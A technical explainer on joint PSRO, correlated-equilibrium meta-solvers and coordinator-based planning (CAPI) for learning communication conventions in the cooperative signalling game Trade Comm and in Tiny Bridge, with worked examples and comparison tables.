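Joint PSRO, or JPSRO, is the version by Marris and colleagues. Its meta-solver returns one distribution over pairs of policies, σ(a, b), where a and b are now whole policies from the pools. With more than two players, the distribution covers every combination of their policies. What the oracle responds to depends on which of the two kinds of equilibrium is being sought.

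For CCE, each player computes one best response per round. Alice looks for the policy a* that maximises

Σ_b σ(b) · G(a*, b), where σ(b) = Σ_a σ(a, b)

She knows how often Bob uses each of his policies but not which of her own policies the device has paired with each one. In a game with three or more players, she would also know how the other players' policies are correlated. With only one partner, she responds as she would in ordinary PSRO to the same frequencies, and the joint distribution affects only which frequencies are possible and what payoff a deviation has to beat.

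For CE, Alice computes a separate best response for each policy a that the device might recommend to her, maximising

Σ_b σ(b | a) · G(a*, b)

Here σ(b | a) is the probability that Bob's policy is b given that her recommendation is a. In the shared-coin example, when her recommendation is convention 1, she knows that Bob is using convention 1 too.

This extra knowledge can decide whether the search continues. Suppose that in the two-convention game Alice still signals as before but always asks for the same kind of item as her own, while Bob still names his item and asks for the one she names. A matched pair now wins half the deals and a mismatched pair wins none, so if the device picks each matched pair half the time, the average is 1/2. In the CE version, when Alice is recommended code 1, she infers that Bob is using code 1 and learns to read his replies, and her new policy wins every deal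 with him. In the CCE version, she doesn't know which code Bob is using. Whatever she signals, Bob would misread it under one of the two codes, so no policy earns more than the 1/2 she already has. Bob can't gain either, so the CCE search stops there. If the device had always picked the same matched pair, the CCE search would have found the perfect convention in the next round.

The CE version's finer responses make the pool larger. Adding one response to every recommendation can double the pool each round, from one policy to 1,024 after ten rounds. Marris and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this growth, and in their own runs they added only the response with the largest gain for each player. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, by Liu, Marris and colleagues, addresses the wider problem of how much computation is needed in games with many players and complex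 visual and motor skills.

The stricter condition, CE, can also rule out good outcomes when interests differ. In Sheriff, one of Marris and colleagues' test games, a smuggler bargains with a sheriff over a bribe. The CCE with the highest total payoff gives the smuggler 13.64 and the sheriff 2.0, while the best CE gives them 0.82 and 0. This problem doesn't arise in a common-payoff game, where the best joint policy is both a CE and a CCE.

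### Choosing the distribution

The meta-solver determines which pairs the oracle trains against. The table lists the main meta-solvers that Marris and colleagues compared and what each would select in the two-convention game.

| Meta-solver | What it selects | Choice between the two conventions | Average payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal weight on every policy | All four pairs equally | 1/2 |
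| Projected replicator dynamics | An approximate Nash equilibrium | Mostly one matched pair, or all four equally from an exactly even start | Just under 1, or 1/2 |
| α-Rank | Where a random walk of improvements spends its time | Each matched pair half the time | About 1 |
| Random joint | One pair, drawn at random | Any one of the four | 0 or 1 |
| Random Dirichlet | Random weights on all pairs | Any mixture | 1/2 on average |
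| Random vertex | A random corner of the CE or CCE polytope | One of the five corners | 1/2, 2/3 or 1 |
| Random maximum-welfare | A random choice among the best-paying equilibria | Matched pairs only | 1 |
| Maximum Gini | The most evenly spread equilibrium | All four pairs equally | 1/2 |

Uniform weights save computation because they require no payoff table, but players keep training against policies that better ones have replaced.

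Projected replicator dynamics applies the evolutionary rule from the signalling games to the policy shares in each pool. Lanctot and colleagues add a floor, so that with K + 1 policies in the pool no share falls below γ/(K + 1), where γ sets the amount of exploration. If there are two conventions, the one with a small lead grows until the other falls to the floor. Each player still draws its policy separately, so the players sometimes follow different conventions.

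α-Rank starts from a map of improvements. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, describe it as a graph with a point for every combination of policies. An arrow leads from one point to another if a single player can make the change and gains by it. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards, and α-Rank gives each point the share of time the walk spends there. Both mismatched pairs have arrows to the matched ones and none lead out again, so almost all the time goes to the matched pairs. Muller and colleagues then separated the result into one distribution per player, which in this example would bring the mismatches back. Marris and colleagues kept it joint.

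α-Rank also fits awkwardly with ordinary best responses. Muller and colleagues construct a five-strategy game in which one strategy beats all the others by a small margin and α-Rank gives it all the weight. The loop never finds it, because each best response chases a larger payoff against some particular strategy already in the pool. They replace the best response with one that maximises how often a new policy beats the old ones, ignoring by how much, and in this game the loop then finds the missing strategy.

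The random joint and random Dirichlet solvers are baselines that ignore the payoffs, so if a random equilibrium does better, that is evidence that restricting the choice to equilibria helps. The random vertex solver chooses such an equilibrium by drawing a random weight for each pair and using linear programming to find the equilibrium with the largest weighted sum of probabilities, which is always at a corner of the set of equilibria. Marris and colleagues found that it explored considerably better than either baseline. They suggest that the restriction narrows the search usefully because no CE recommends a policy that another policy strictly beats against every partner.

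The maximum-welfare solver looks for the highest total payoff. In a common-payoff meta-game, it can do this without linear programming by putting its weight on the largest entries in the table. If one pair of policies is better than all the rest, each player trains against the other's policy in that pair, and the search stops once neither can raise the payoff by changing policy alone. This is close to alternating maximisation and can fail in the same way. When several pairs tie for the best payoff, choosing among them at random lets the oracle try each in turn, which Marris and colleagues consider essential to keep the method from stalling. The random vertex solver sometimes trains players against a lower-paying equilibrium, whose policies the maximum-welfare solver would never use.

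The last solver in the table comes from the same paper. Gini impurity is the probability that two independent draws from a distribution differ, 1 − Σσ(a, b)². The maximum-Gini equilibrium is the solution of a quadratic programme:

maximise −½ Σ σ(a, b)²

subject to the CE or CCE inequalities, σ(a, b) ≥ 0 and Σ σ(a, b) = 1

Spreading the weight evenly makes the sum of squares small. The objective curves the same way everywhere, so it has exactly one solution, which a computer can find in polynomial time. Ortiz and colleagues earlier proposed the equilibrium with the highest Shannon entropy, another measure of spread, but it is slow to compute for large tables.

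The maximum Gini criterion is meant to give robustness, but in the two-convention game it selects the worst equilibrium. This is less of a drawback in training than in play. In the modified game where the CCE search stopped, maximum Gini would put a quarter of the weight on each pair, for an average payoff of 1/4. A best response to that mixture earns 1/2, for instance by following the whole of convention 1, so the search continues.

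A variant replaces the zero on the right of the inequalities with a number ε. A positive ε also allows distributions in which players could gain up to ε by disobeying, while a negative ε means that obeying must be strictly better. Minimising ε and then maximising Gini impurity gives the shared coin for the two conventions and the coin-flipping light at the crossing.

No solver is best throughout. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared uniform weights, α-Rank and projected replicator dynamics on zero-sum games. Uniform weights led early on but then levelled off, and switching solvers partway through gave better results. The distribution used for training also need not be the one used to judge the pool, although *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard PSRO uses the same solver for both. Marris and colleagues also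 score each pool by its highest-payoff equilibrium, so a solver that trains on poor pairs can still score well if it finds a good one. In a common-payoff game, the designer can take the best pair from the pool and play it without a correlation device.

### What convergence guarantees

Marris and colleagues prove that JPSRO ends at an equilibrium of the full game. In each round, the meta-solver's distribution is a CCE of the meta-game, so no player can gain by deviating to a policy already in the pool. If a player can gain by deviating in the full game, the best response must therefore be a new policy, which is added to the pool. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the pools eventually stop growing. When no best response improves a player's payoff, no other deviation does either, and the distribution is a CCE of the full game. The same argument works for CE, with one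 best response per recommendation. The worst case takes exponential time, though they report much faster convergence in practice.

The argument requires the meta-solver to return an exact equilibrium. If it returns an approximate equilibrium with ε > 0, the profitable deviation may already be in the pool, and adding it again changes nothing. The argument also gives no guarantee for uniform weights, α-Rank or the two random baselines.

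A solver that changes its answer from round to round can prevent convergence if the program updates only one player at a time. Marris and colleagues give the example of a pool with two CCEs, where only Alice can improve on the first and only Bob can improve on the second. If the solver always picks the first on Bob's turn and the second on Alice's, the pool never grows. Choosing the equilibrium at random, independently of whose turn it is, avoids this problem.

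The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, not the best one. A run in the two-item game can end after a single round of new policies. Both players start with uniformly random play. Against a random Bob, Alice wins one deal in eight provided she offers the item she holds, whatever she signals and whichever item she asks for. Suppose the program breaks such ties by taking the first option on its list, so that both players always signal red and always ask for the lamp. The meta-game is then:

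| | Bob plays at random | Bob always asks for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays at random | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Alice always asks for the lamp | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Asking for the lamp is better against either partner, so the bottom-right cell is the only CE and the only CCE, and every exact equilibrium solver must return it. No player can improve on it by changing strategy alone, because it is one of the equilibria worth 1/I² in which each player always asks for the same item. The method has converged, as the theorem guarantees, but to an equilibrium with a quarter of the best score.

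Other ways of breaking ties would give the first policies different signals that later responses could use. Marris and colleagues say that the starting policies limit which equilibria the method can reach. Their exact CCE solvers reached the best payoff in three-item Trade Comm, but the proof doesn't explain why. In Sheriff, the random maximum-welfare solver converged to an equilibrium with less than the highest total payoff.

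There is probably no general method that is both fast and guaranteed to avoid poor equilibria. *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021), which extends PSRO to very large populations of players, cites a proof that steering learning towards high-paying correlated equilibria is NP-hard in general. Farina makes a similar distinction for sequential games with hidden information, where a program can find some CCE in polynomial time but can't pick the best one.

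Some methods make better equilibria more likely but don't guarantee them. In *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) build a policy in each round that imitates the best-paying behaviour so far, and keep each new response close to it. This tended to find better equilibria than plain PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma. Changing the meta-solver can also help. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in Tiny Bridge, a small cooperative bidding game, solvers based on total payoff or bargaining theory were among those that came closest to the optimum. Projected replicator dynamics was also among them, so a solver can reach high payoffs without being designed to seek them.

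## What correlated-equilibrium sampling achieved in the trading game

Marris and colleagues tested joint PSRO on Trade Comm with three items and three utterances. Every exact equilibrium solver led the players to a perfect convention, while older solvers such as uniform weights made no progress. The way the program handled ties and unused signals seems to have mattered more than correlation keeping compatible policies together, an explanation that doesn't fit the details of the experiment. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with a different rule for ties, joint PSRO no longer reached the best payoff.

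### The experiment and its results

With only three items, a program can search the whole game tree, so Marris and colleagues computed all best responses and payoffs exactly. Differences between runs therefore come from the meta-solver and not from randomness in training. Both players started with uniformly random play and added a policy in every round, and each run lasted at most six hours. Solvers that involve chance got five runs each, which the charts average, and deterministic solvers got one.

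In the CCE version, four equilibrium solvers reached the best payoff: maximum Gini, its variant with the smallest possible ε, random vertex and random maximum-welfare. Maximum Gini fell short of it with a small positive ε, set to a hundredth of the value that would allow equal weight on every pair of policies. In the CE version, all the equilibrium solvers reached the best payoff, apparently including the one with the positive ε.

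The other solvers had mixed results. α-Rank performed well even though it doesn't search for a correlated equilibrium, a result Marris and colleagues call unexpected. Random joint, which ignores payoffs, made slow progress, while uniform weights and projected replicator dynamics made none. Marris and colleagues conclude that traditional PSRO solvers "cannot cope with this cooperative setting". That is too strong if α-Rank counts as a traditional PSRO solver, and other researchers had already used it with PSRO.

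### Correlation and three other explanations

With two players, correlation does not directly affect the best responses in the CCE version, because Alice responds only to how often Bob uses each of his policies. So α-Rank would have produced the same best responses if Marris and colleagues had split its joint distribution into a separate distribution for each player. α-Rank's advantage over replicator dynamics must have come from how often it used each policy. Correlation could still matter indirectly, by changing which distributions count as equilibria and how a finished pool scores.

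In the CE version, the best response does depend on the pairing. But the exact solvers reached the best payoff in both versions, so they didn't need the pairing information in the three-item game.

Restricting the search to equilibria fits the results better but can't be the whole explanation. It was enough for all the exact solvers, but without it α-Rank still did well and random joint made some progress. Random exploration wasn't necessary either, because maximum Gini worked and involves no chance.

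A third possibility is that players learn best against a partner who sticks to one convention. Random joint always provides such a partner, and random maximum-welfare often does. But maximum Gini also succeeded, even though it spreads its weight over many policies.

Marris and colleagues write that a meta-solver has to balance exploitation, robustness and exploration. Maximum-welfare solvers exploit the best policies found so far. Maximum Gini makes new policies robust by training them against many partners. Random vertex explores, and the researchers compare it to the "exploiter" policies used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. They suggest that switching between solvers from round to round might combine these strengths.

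Trade Comm gives little reason to combine different kinds of solver, because one solver of each kind reached the best payoff on its own. In the bargaining game Sheriff, however, the random vertex solver found many new policies but few useful ones.

### Signals that nobody has used

Two details of the software may explain the results better. A best response to Bob doesn't specify what Alice should do in situations that Bob never brings about, and the program by Marris and colleagues has her play randomly in them. According to Liu and colleagues, the program also broke ties between equally good actions by choosing the first one on its list.

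The following reconstruction applies both rules to the two-item game. It is worked out here from the published settings, and neither paper tests it.

1. As in the earlier example, both players respond to random play by always signalling red, offering the item they hold and asking for the lamp, the first item on the list. They win one deal out of four.
2. Each now responds to the other's new policy. Neither can gain, but the program still computes a response. Since Alice never signals green, it makes Bob play at random if he hears green. In the same way, it makes Alice play at random after a green reply.
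3. Suppose the meta-solver gives these latest policies some weight. When Alice holds the kettle, signalling red never wins, because Bob then always asks for the lamp. If she signals green, he may make a random request, which is right one time in four. She therefore starts to signal green for the kettle and red for the lamp, and Bob does the same in his replies to red.

The third-round policies win 3/8 of the deals when they play each other, up from 1/4. More importantly, the signals now carry information that later responses can use. A code begins to form because one signal was unused and the partner reacted to it at random, which is better than reacting in a way that always loses.

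This works only if the run continues after the second round. The published algorithm stops when neither player can gain, which would leave the players with a payoff of 1/4. The exact solvers reached the best payoff, so their runs presumably continued past such points.

The solver must also give weight to new policies that score no higher than the old ones. Maximum Gini does this by spreading its weight over tied pairs, and the random solvers sometimes do it. A solver that kept returning the same pair would stay at 1/4 forever, the kind of stalling that Marris and colleagues warn about.

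Uniform weights and replicator dynamics instead fail because they always keep some weight on the random starting policy. A partner who plays at random uses every signal, so the program has no unused signals to fill in. In the two-item game, Alice and Bob compute the same policies in every round, always signalling red and asking for the lamp. With three items, the same failure leaves them with 1/9 of the best payoff.

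The maximum-Gini solver with a positive ε has a milder form of the same problem. In the second round of the three-item game, it puts 99 per cent of its weight on the pair of new policies and 1 per cent on the pair in which both play at random. Because of that 1 per cent, a partner might still use any signal.

| Meta-solver | Weight on random play in the second round | Result in the CCE version |
|---|---|---|
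| Uniform | Half | No progress |
| Projected replicator dynamics | Small but never zero | No progress |
| Maximum Gini, positive ε | 1 per cent | Missed the best payoff |
| Random joint | All or none, by chance | Slow progress |
| α-Rank | Almost none | Performed well |
| Exact CCE solvers | None | Best payoff |

Two results fit less well. α-Rank probably leaves a tiny weight on random play, so its result fits only if the program rounds that weight to zero. The positive ε apparently did no harm in the CE version, possibly because a player who is recommended the new policy there can infer that the partner isn't playing at random.

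### A different rule for ties

Liu and colleagues reran joint PSRO as a baseline for a neural version of the method. Their exact best responses spread play evenly over tied actions instead of taking the first. Over five runs of three-item Trade Comm, the players still approached a CCE, but not one with the best payoff. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier rule of taking the first tied action, which they say had given the players an "implicit coordination bias".

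The reconstruction suggests that this bias would work by leaving some signals unused. If both players break ties by taking the first signal on the list, the other signals can still acquire a meaning. If they spread ties evenly, they use every signal from the first round, but none of them means anything. Liu and colleagues point out that from a random start, a best response that spreads ties evenly makes no progress in Trade Comm, because neither player responds to the other's signals yet. They therefore used a different starting policy for this game, although they started all their other games with random play.

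Random play can be a poor starting policy in Trade Comm, although Marris and colleagues call it a reasonable one. If the first Bob instead happened to ask for the lamp after red and the kettle after green, Alice would have a reason to name her item in the first round.

However, the tie rule may not be the only cause of the lower score. Liu and colleagues used a maximum-Gini solver with ε = 0.01 in all their experiments because they needed it for numerical stability. Marris and colleagues had already seen a maximum-Gini solver with a positive ε fail in the CCE version. The ε in that solver was at most 0.01, because it was a hundredth of an average gain and no gain in this game exceeds 1. Testing an exact solver with ties spread evenly would separate the two causes.

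Liu and colleagues also report that in three-item Trade Comm, their solver gave an average of 234 pairs of policies a probability above 0.001 each, more than in any of their other five OpenSpiel games. Only 12 pairs had a probability above 0.01.

The 2021 result shows that joint PSRO can find a perfect convention, but not how reliably it does so. Most of the solvers ran only once, with one fixed order of options, so repeating the run would give the same result. A seemingly harmless change, such as shuffling that order separately for each player and situation, might give a different one.

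### From three items to ten

The game with three items is very small. Its tree has 6,561 end points, compared with 100 million for ten items and ten utterances. Marris and colleagues also stored every policy as a table, and the worst case takes exponential time.

The pool also adds computation. If each player has K policies, the payoff table has K² entries and a CE must satisfy 2K(K − 1) inequalities. The largest number Liu and colleagues report for their OpenSpiel games is 64 policies per player, which gives 4,096 entries and 8,064 inequalities. Removing duplicate and strictly dominated policies, both of which Marris and colleagues say are common in joint PSRO, reduces these numbers.

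A reinforcement learner would also find it much harder than an exact search to discover the value of an unused signal. Signalling green to a partner who plays at random wins one deal in eight with two items, but only one in 1,728 with twelve. Computing an exact best response reveals even this small advantage immediately, but a learner could easily miss it. The planner that solved most runs of the twelve-item game doesn't depend on finding a win by chance.

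*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (first released in 2023) compared 16 meta-solvers for PSRO on twelve benchmark games, including a larger version of Trade Comm with ten items and ten utterances. The paper's main contribution is a stronger best response for PSRO that looks ahead with a tree search and uses a neural network to estimate the hidden information, but this comparison used PSRO without search.

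The paper shows the Trade Comm results only as curves, with no scores or ranking in the text. For the games as a whole, it reports that correlated-equilibrium solvers could become unstable and even fail as the pool grew. In Tiny Bridge, the other common-payoff game, the solvers that came closest to the optimum included those that choose an equilibrium by Nash bargaining, but not maximum Gini.

Nash bargaining maximises the product of what the players gain over having no agreement. In a common-payoff game, both players gain the same amount, so the product is the square of that gain, which is largest when the shared payoff is highest. A Nash bargaining solver therefore has the same objective in these games as a maximum-welfare solver.

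The paper's method of scoring a pool also puts maximum Gini at a disadvantage. It combines each player's policies into one average policy and has the two averages play each other. This discards the correlation, so two perfect conventions that clash would score 1/2 instead of 1. A low score for a correlated solver could therefore mean that the players had found either no code or several good ones. The joint scores that Marris and colleagues used avoid this problem.

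The same paper has some evidence from the negotiation game Deal or No Deal that maximum Gini makes players robust. Two players split a set of items that they value differently, so this is not a common-payoff game. In tests with 129 human participants, pairs of a human and an agent trained with maximum Gini earned an average of 6.69 points per player, compared with 6.18 when the agent was trained by ordinary self-play and 6.93 when both players were human. But the maximum Gini agent's search also maximised the product of both players' payoffs, which the paper gives as another possible reason for its success.

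### Neural populations and newer solvers

The neural version by Liu and colleagues stores all policies in one network, and a short list of numbers selects which policy the network plays. In each round, the method learns a new best response while the older policies stay fixed, then trains the network to reproduce the new policy without losing the old ones. Skills such as walking or seeing carry over from one policy to the next, so the learner doesn't have to start again each round.

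In three-item Trade Comm, this version also converged towards a CCE without reaching the best payoff. It did better in a control task where one player moves the rear leg of a simulated cheetah, the other moves the front leg, and both get the same reward for running forwards. In early rounds, the player with the rear leg lifted the unskilled partner's leg out of the way, and later the two learned to run together. Over 16 rounds, they reached a higher average return than players trained by self-play, with less variation between runs. But this task doesn't require a code, because both players can see the positions of all the joints.

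In another of their experiments, on a capture-the-flag game, learners that started from scratch found no improvement after the third round, but learners that reused parts of the trained network did. A population method that relied on the weaker learners for best responses would have stopped too early and wrongly reported an equilibrium. The same mistake would occur in Trade Comm if the learner never tried an unused signal.

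Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, train best responses more efficiently by using recorded joint play. A learner trained this way can misjudge actions that the recorded players rarely took, so one version of the method adds exploration during data collection. That version gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency in their tests. Trade Comm would probably need it too, because recordings of players who only signal red don't show what happens when a player signals green.

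*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* searches for new meta-solvers by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a solver's code. The search favours versions that leave players little to gain by switching policy. The solver it found and a simplified version that moves weight towards policies with above-average payoffs ranked in the top three on each of 18 games. These were variants of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Blotto and Battleship, and the paper leaves cooperative games to future work.

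Its set-up would be a poor fit for Trade Comm. Like ordinary PSRO, it can't represent a shared coin flip. The players start by playing randomly, and their best responses choose evenly among tied actions, which in Trade Comm leaves them guessing each other's items. The search would still give such a solver a perfect score, because neither player can gain by switching.

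## Planning from information both players share

A planner can treat the whole team as one decision-maker that acts on what both players know, instead of training each player against a partner or a pool of partners, as the earlier methods do. In Trade Comm this removes the main obstacle, because both players then learn a new meaning for red at the same time. One such planner found a perfect convention for twelve items in 30 of 32 runs. But the decision-maker has an enormous number of options at every step.

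### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the players have seen. In Trade Comm, the coordinator hears both utterances but sees neither item. Because the right signal depends on what Alice holds, the coordinator gives her a prescription, an instruction that specifies what to do for each private observation she might have. For example, the prescription might be "signal red for the lamp and green for the kettle", and Alice then sends the signal that matches her item.

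The players don't need an actual coordinator during the game. The coordinator's choices depend only on public information, so Alice and Bob can each use a copy of the plan to work out the same prescriptions. The copies must match in every detail, including the rule for breaking ties. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team loses nothing by planning this way, because any joint policy can be rewritten as a coordinator's plan with the same average payoff, and vice versa.

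The coordinator has a one-player task. The items are still hidden, but the coordinator can summarise everything relevant in a public belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden facts given only what all players have observed. So the coordinator can use dynamic programming, which a single member of a team can't apply directly.

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the saving with two controllers who each make a yes-or-no choice. Each sees a private yes-or-no reading, and both see a third, shared one. Each controller has 16 possible policies, so there are 256 pairs to check. A coordinator can handle the two values of the shared reading separately. Each value has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, so 32 checks are enough.

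Improving one player at a time would not have led to this result. If Bob reacts differently to red and green even when the colours mean nothing, Alice's best response may also have to depend on the colour. The players can safely ignore such details only if they plan to do so together.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that earlier researchers had used versions of the idea for particular patterns of sharing, such as players who pool their observations periodically. Sokota's thesis describes the range of possible coordinators. If the players see everything, the coordinator can pick an action for each of them. A coordinator who sees nothing must choose the entire joint policy at once, which means searching the full payoff table. Dibangoye and colleagues independently developed a version in which the coordinator sees only how many steps have passed.

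Sokota used ordinary Q-learning to train three coordinators to choose prescriptions in the six Tiny Hanabi games. One received the public observations, one received only the time step, and one received no input. With well-chosen settings, all three solved all six games, including game C, which no separate learner had solved. With middling settings, the coordinator that received the public observations still solved all six, while the other two solved four and five because they ran out of training time.

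### Two items as one player's problem

In the two-item game, the coordinator makes three decisions: Alice's signal, Bob's reply and the pair of requests. Before the first, all four deals are equally likely. After each utterance, the coordinator keeps the deals in which the prescription would have produced that utterance, drops the others and rescales. If γ is Alice's prescription and u is what she signals, the rule is

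new belief(s₁, s₂) ∝ old belief(s₁, s₂) · [γ(s₁) = u]

The same signal can therefore lead to different updates. Hearing red rules out the kettle if Alice's prescription was red for the lamp and green for the kettle, but it rules out nothing if the prescription was red for both. The update depends on what she would have done with the other item, which the coordinator knows from the prescription.

The next table follows a deal in which Alice has the lamp and Bob has the kettle. Both prescriptions use red for the lamp and green for the kettle. Each column heading lists Alice's item first.

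| Moment | Lamp, lamp | Lamp, kettle | Kettle, lamp | Kettle, kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the deal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After Alice signals red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| After Bob signals green | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To choose well, the coordinator works backwards from the requests. With |C₁| candidates left for Alice's item and |C₂| for Bob's, the players can win at most min(|C₁|, |C₂|) of the remaining deals, as before, so the best chance of a successful trade is

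value of the belief = 1 / max(|C₁|, |C₂|)

If both items are known, this is 1. If either player's item is still uncertain, it is 1/2.

Moving back one step, the coordinator considers Bob's reply. If Alice has revealed her item, a prescription under which Bob names his own leads to a belief worth 1, and one under which he always says red leads to a belief worth 1/2. If Alice has revealed nothing, every reply leads to 1/2. Her own four prescriptions then have these values:

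| Alice's signal for the lamp | Her signal for the kettle | What the coordinator learns | Value with the best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Nothing | 1/2 |
| Green | Green | Nothing | 1/2 |
| Red | Green | Her item | 1 |
| Green | Red | Her item | 1 |

Under the silent convention, Alice gains nothing by naming her item because Bob's policy is fixed and ignores her. The coordinator instead scores her signal by the best play that can follow it, including play in which Bob uses the signal. Two prescriptions tie for the highest score, and the coordinator can choose either because both copies of the plan will then contain the same code.

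The effect is even clearer in the requests. When two players have named their items but each still asks for the kind it already holds, neither gains until both base their requests on what the other named. The coordinator chooses both requests together, so it can make both changes in a single decision.

This calculation needs only 2,320 checks, although the game has 4,194,304 joint policies. There are nine possible beliefs before the requests, with 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of request prescriptions to check for each, which makes 2,304 checks. The two signalling steps add the other 16.

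### Why the coordinator's choices multiply

A prescription must specify an action for every private observation a player might hold, so a player with A possible actions and n possible private observations has Aⁿ prescriptions. This number grows exponentially with n. Using a coordinator therefore avoids the difficulty of coordinating two learners, but the coordinator has to choose from a very long list.

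| Items | Prescriptions for one utterance | Pairs of prescriptions for the requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 27 | 531,441 |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁵¹ |
| 15 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁷⁰ |

With three items, a computer can still finish the whole calculation, which takes about 26 million checks. With twelve, it can't examine all the options for even one pair of requests. Some difficulty of this kind was to be expected, since finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete in general.

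One response is to plan only for the current situation. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) does this with a virtual coordinator that tracks past prescriptions and newly shared information. Cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), which Sokota and colleagues introduced in the thesis and the 2021 paper, instead examines a sample of the prescriptions and learns which ones are worth sampling.

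### How CAPI chooses a prescription

CAPI has a policy, which proposes prescriptions, and a value network, which estimates how much the team can expect to earn from a given public belief. Sokota and colleagues describe what happens at each decision:

1. CAPI takes the current public belief.
2. The policy turns this belief into probabilities for the possible prescriptions.
3. CAPI collects K candidates, either by sampling or by taking the K most likely. In the experiments, K was 10,000.
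4. It scores each candidate by the immediate reward it can expect plus the estimated value of the belief that will follow, averaged over the possible public observations.
5. It trains the policy to make the best candidate more likely, and the value network to predict that candidate's score.
6. It plays the best candidate, or sometimes a random one from the list in order to explore.

In symbols, the score of candidate Γ at belief b is

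q(Γ) = r(b, Γ) + Σ_o P(o | b, Γ) · v(b′)

where r is the expected reward, o is what the players publicly observe next, and v(b′) is the network's estimate for the resulting belief b′. CAPI computes everything except v exactly from the rules of the game. In Trade Comm, r is zero for the utterances, so CAPI can judge a code only through the value network. The requests end the game and need no estimate. Accurate scores therefore appear there first, and the network can then learn that beliefs with fewer remaining deals are worth more.

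There are 6 × 10⁵¹ pairs of request prescriptions, too many to store a probability for each, so CAPI uses a factored policy, an idea from the Bayesian action decoder. The policy keeps a separate row of probabilities for each item a player might hold, and draws the action for each item independently. For requests in the twelve-item game, each of the two players has twelve rows of 144 entries, for a total of 3,456 probabilities.

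CAPI must also compress the belief, so it gives its network the public history and, for each player, a list of the private observations still consistent with the prescriptions so far. In twelve-item Trade Comm, two lists of twelve yes-or-no marks replace a table of 144 possible deals without losing any information. Sokota and colleagues took this compression from DeepStack, a poker program.

### Why the search can leave a local optimum

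A factored policy can't express every useful mixture of prescriptions, because it samples each row independently. In the two-item game, a coordinator might want to split the probability evenly between the two codes that name Alice's item. The factored policy would then give red and green probability 1/2 each in both rows, which also puts a total probability of 1/2 on the two prescriptions that reveal nothing. Two players flipping separate coins have the same problem.

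A program that adjusts such a policy gradually can also get stuck. Suppose the players have revealed nothing, and under the current prescriptions both always ask for the lamp. They win only when both hold lamps. To also win when both hold kettles, they must change two rows, so that Alice asks for a kettle when she has one and Bob does the same, but changing either row alone gains nothing.

CAPI's search can make both changes at once. If each row has a 5 per cent chance of producing the new request, about 25 of the 10,000 candidates will contain both changes. CAPI scores each candidate as a whole, so it can find the improvement and then train both rows towards it. It can still fail to escape the poor equilibrium if the sample misses the right combination or the value network scores it badly.

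With twelve items, there are 12¹², or nearly nine trillion, possible utterance prescriptions. Of these, 12! are perfect codes, which give every item its own signal. That is about one in 18,600, so a sample of 10,000 uniformly random candidates has about a 42 per cent chance of containing at least one. Having many equally good codes makes the coordinator's search easier, although it causes a lot of trouble for players who learn separately.

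Once both players have named their items, a random pair of requests has a 1 in 20,736 chance of being correct, and a batch of random pairs contains a correct one about 38 per cent of the time. CAPI relies on finding a correct pair by chance mainly at the beginning, since its policy soon favours choices that have scored well.

### Results in Trade Comm and Tiny Bridge

In the twelve-item game, CAPI found a perfect convention in 30 of 32 runs after 2,000 episodes and came close in the other two. Sokota's thesis reports an earlier test with fifteen items, in which CAPI solved the game in 25 of 32 runs and nearly solved it in the other seven.

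In the larger game, which has fifteen items, only about one utterance prescription in 335,000 is a perfect code, so a random batch of 10,000 contains one just 3 per cent of the time. CAPI still succeeded in most runs, which suggests that its policy can build a good code gradually, without drawing a complete one at the start.

Sokota and colleagues also tested Abstracted Tiny Bridge, a cooperative version of the bidding in contract bridge. Each player gets one of twelve hands. The players take turns to bid, and their payoff depends on the final contract and both hands. A bid gives information about the bidder's hand but also rules out some of the remaining contracts, so communicating limits the players' later choices in a way it doesn't in Trade Comm. The game has over 50,000 non-terminal states.

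| Game | Episodes for CAPI | Runs that CAPI solved | Runs that each separate learner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Comm, 12 items | 2,000 | 30 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Trade Comm, 15 items | 2,000 | 25 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Abstracted Tiny Bridge | 100,000 | 18 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

CAPI was less dependable in bridge. Three of its runs scored below many of the ordinary learners' runs, which Sokota attributes to the value network being harder to train on a more complicated game. The researchers also used a different version of CAPI for each game. In Trade Comm, one network produced both the policy and the values, and CAPI sampled its candidates. In bridge, CAPI kept a separate policy table for each public history, took the most likely candidates, and sometimes set a random row to uniform for exploration.

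The episode counts make CAPI seem to need far less computation than it does. An ordinary learner's episode is one deal, with one signal, one reply and one pair of requests, while a CAPI episode plays out every public branch that can occur. In twelve-item Trade Comm, that can mean one decision for Alice's signal, twelve for Bob's reply and 144 for the requests. With 10,000 candidate prescriptions per decision, CAPI can score about 1.6 million prescriptions in one episode and about 3 billion in 2,000 episodes, whereas the ordinary learners had up to 100 million deals.

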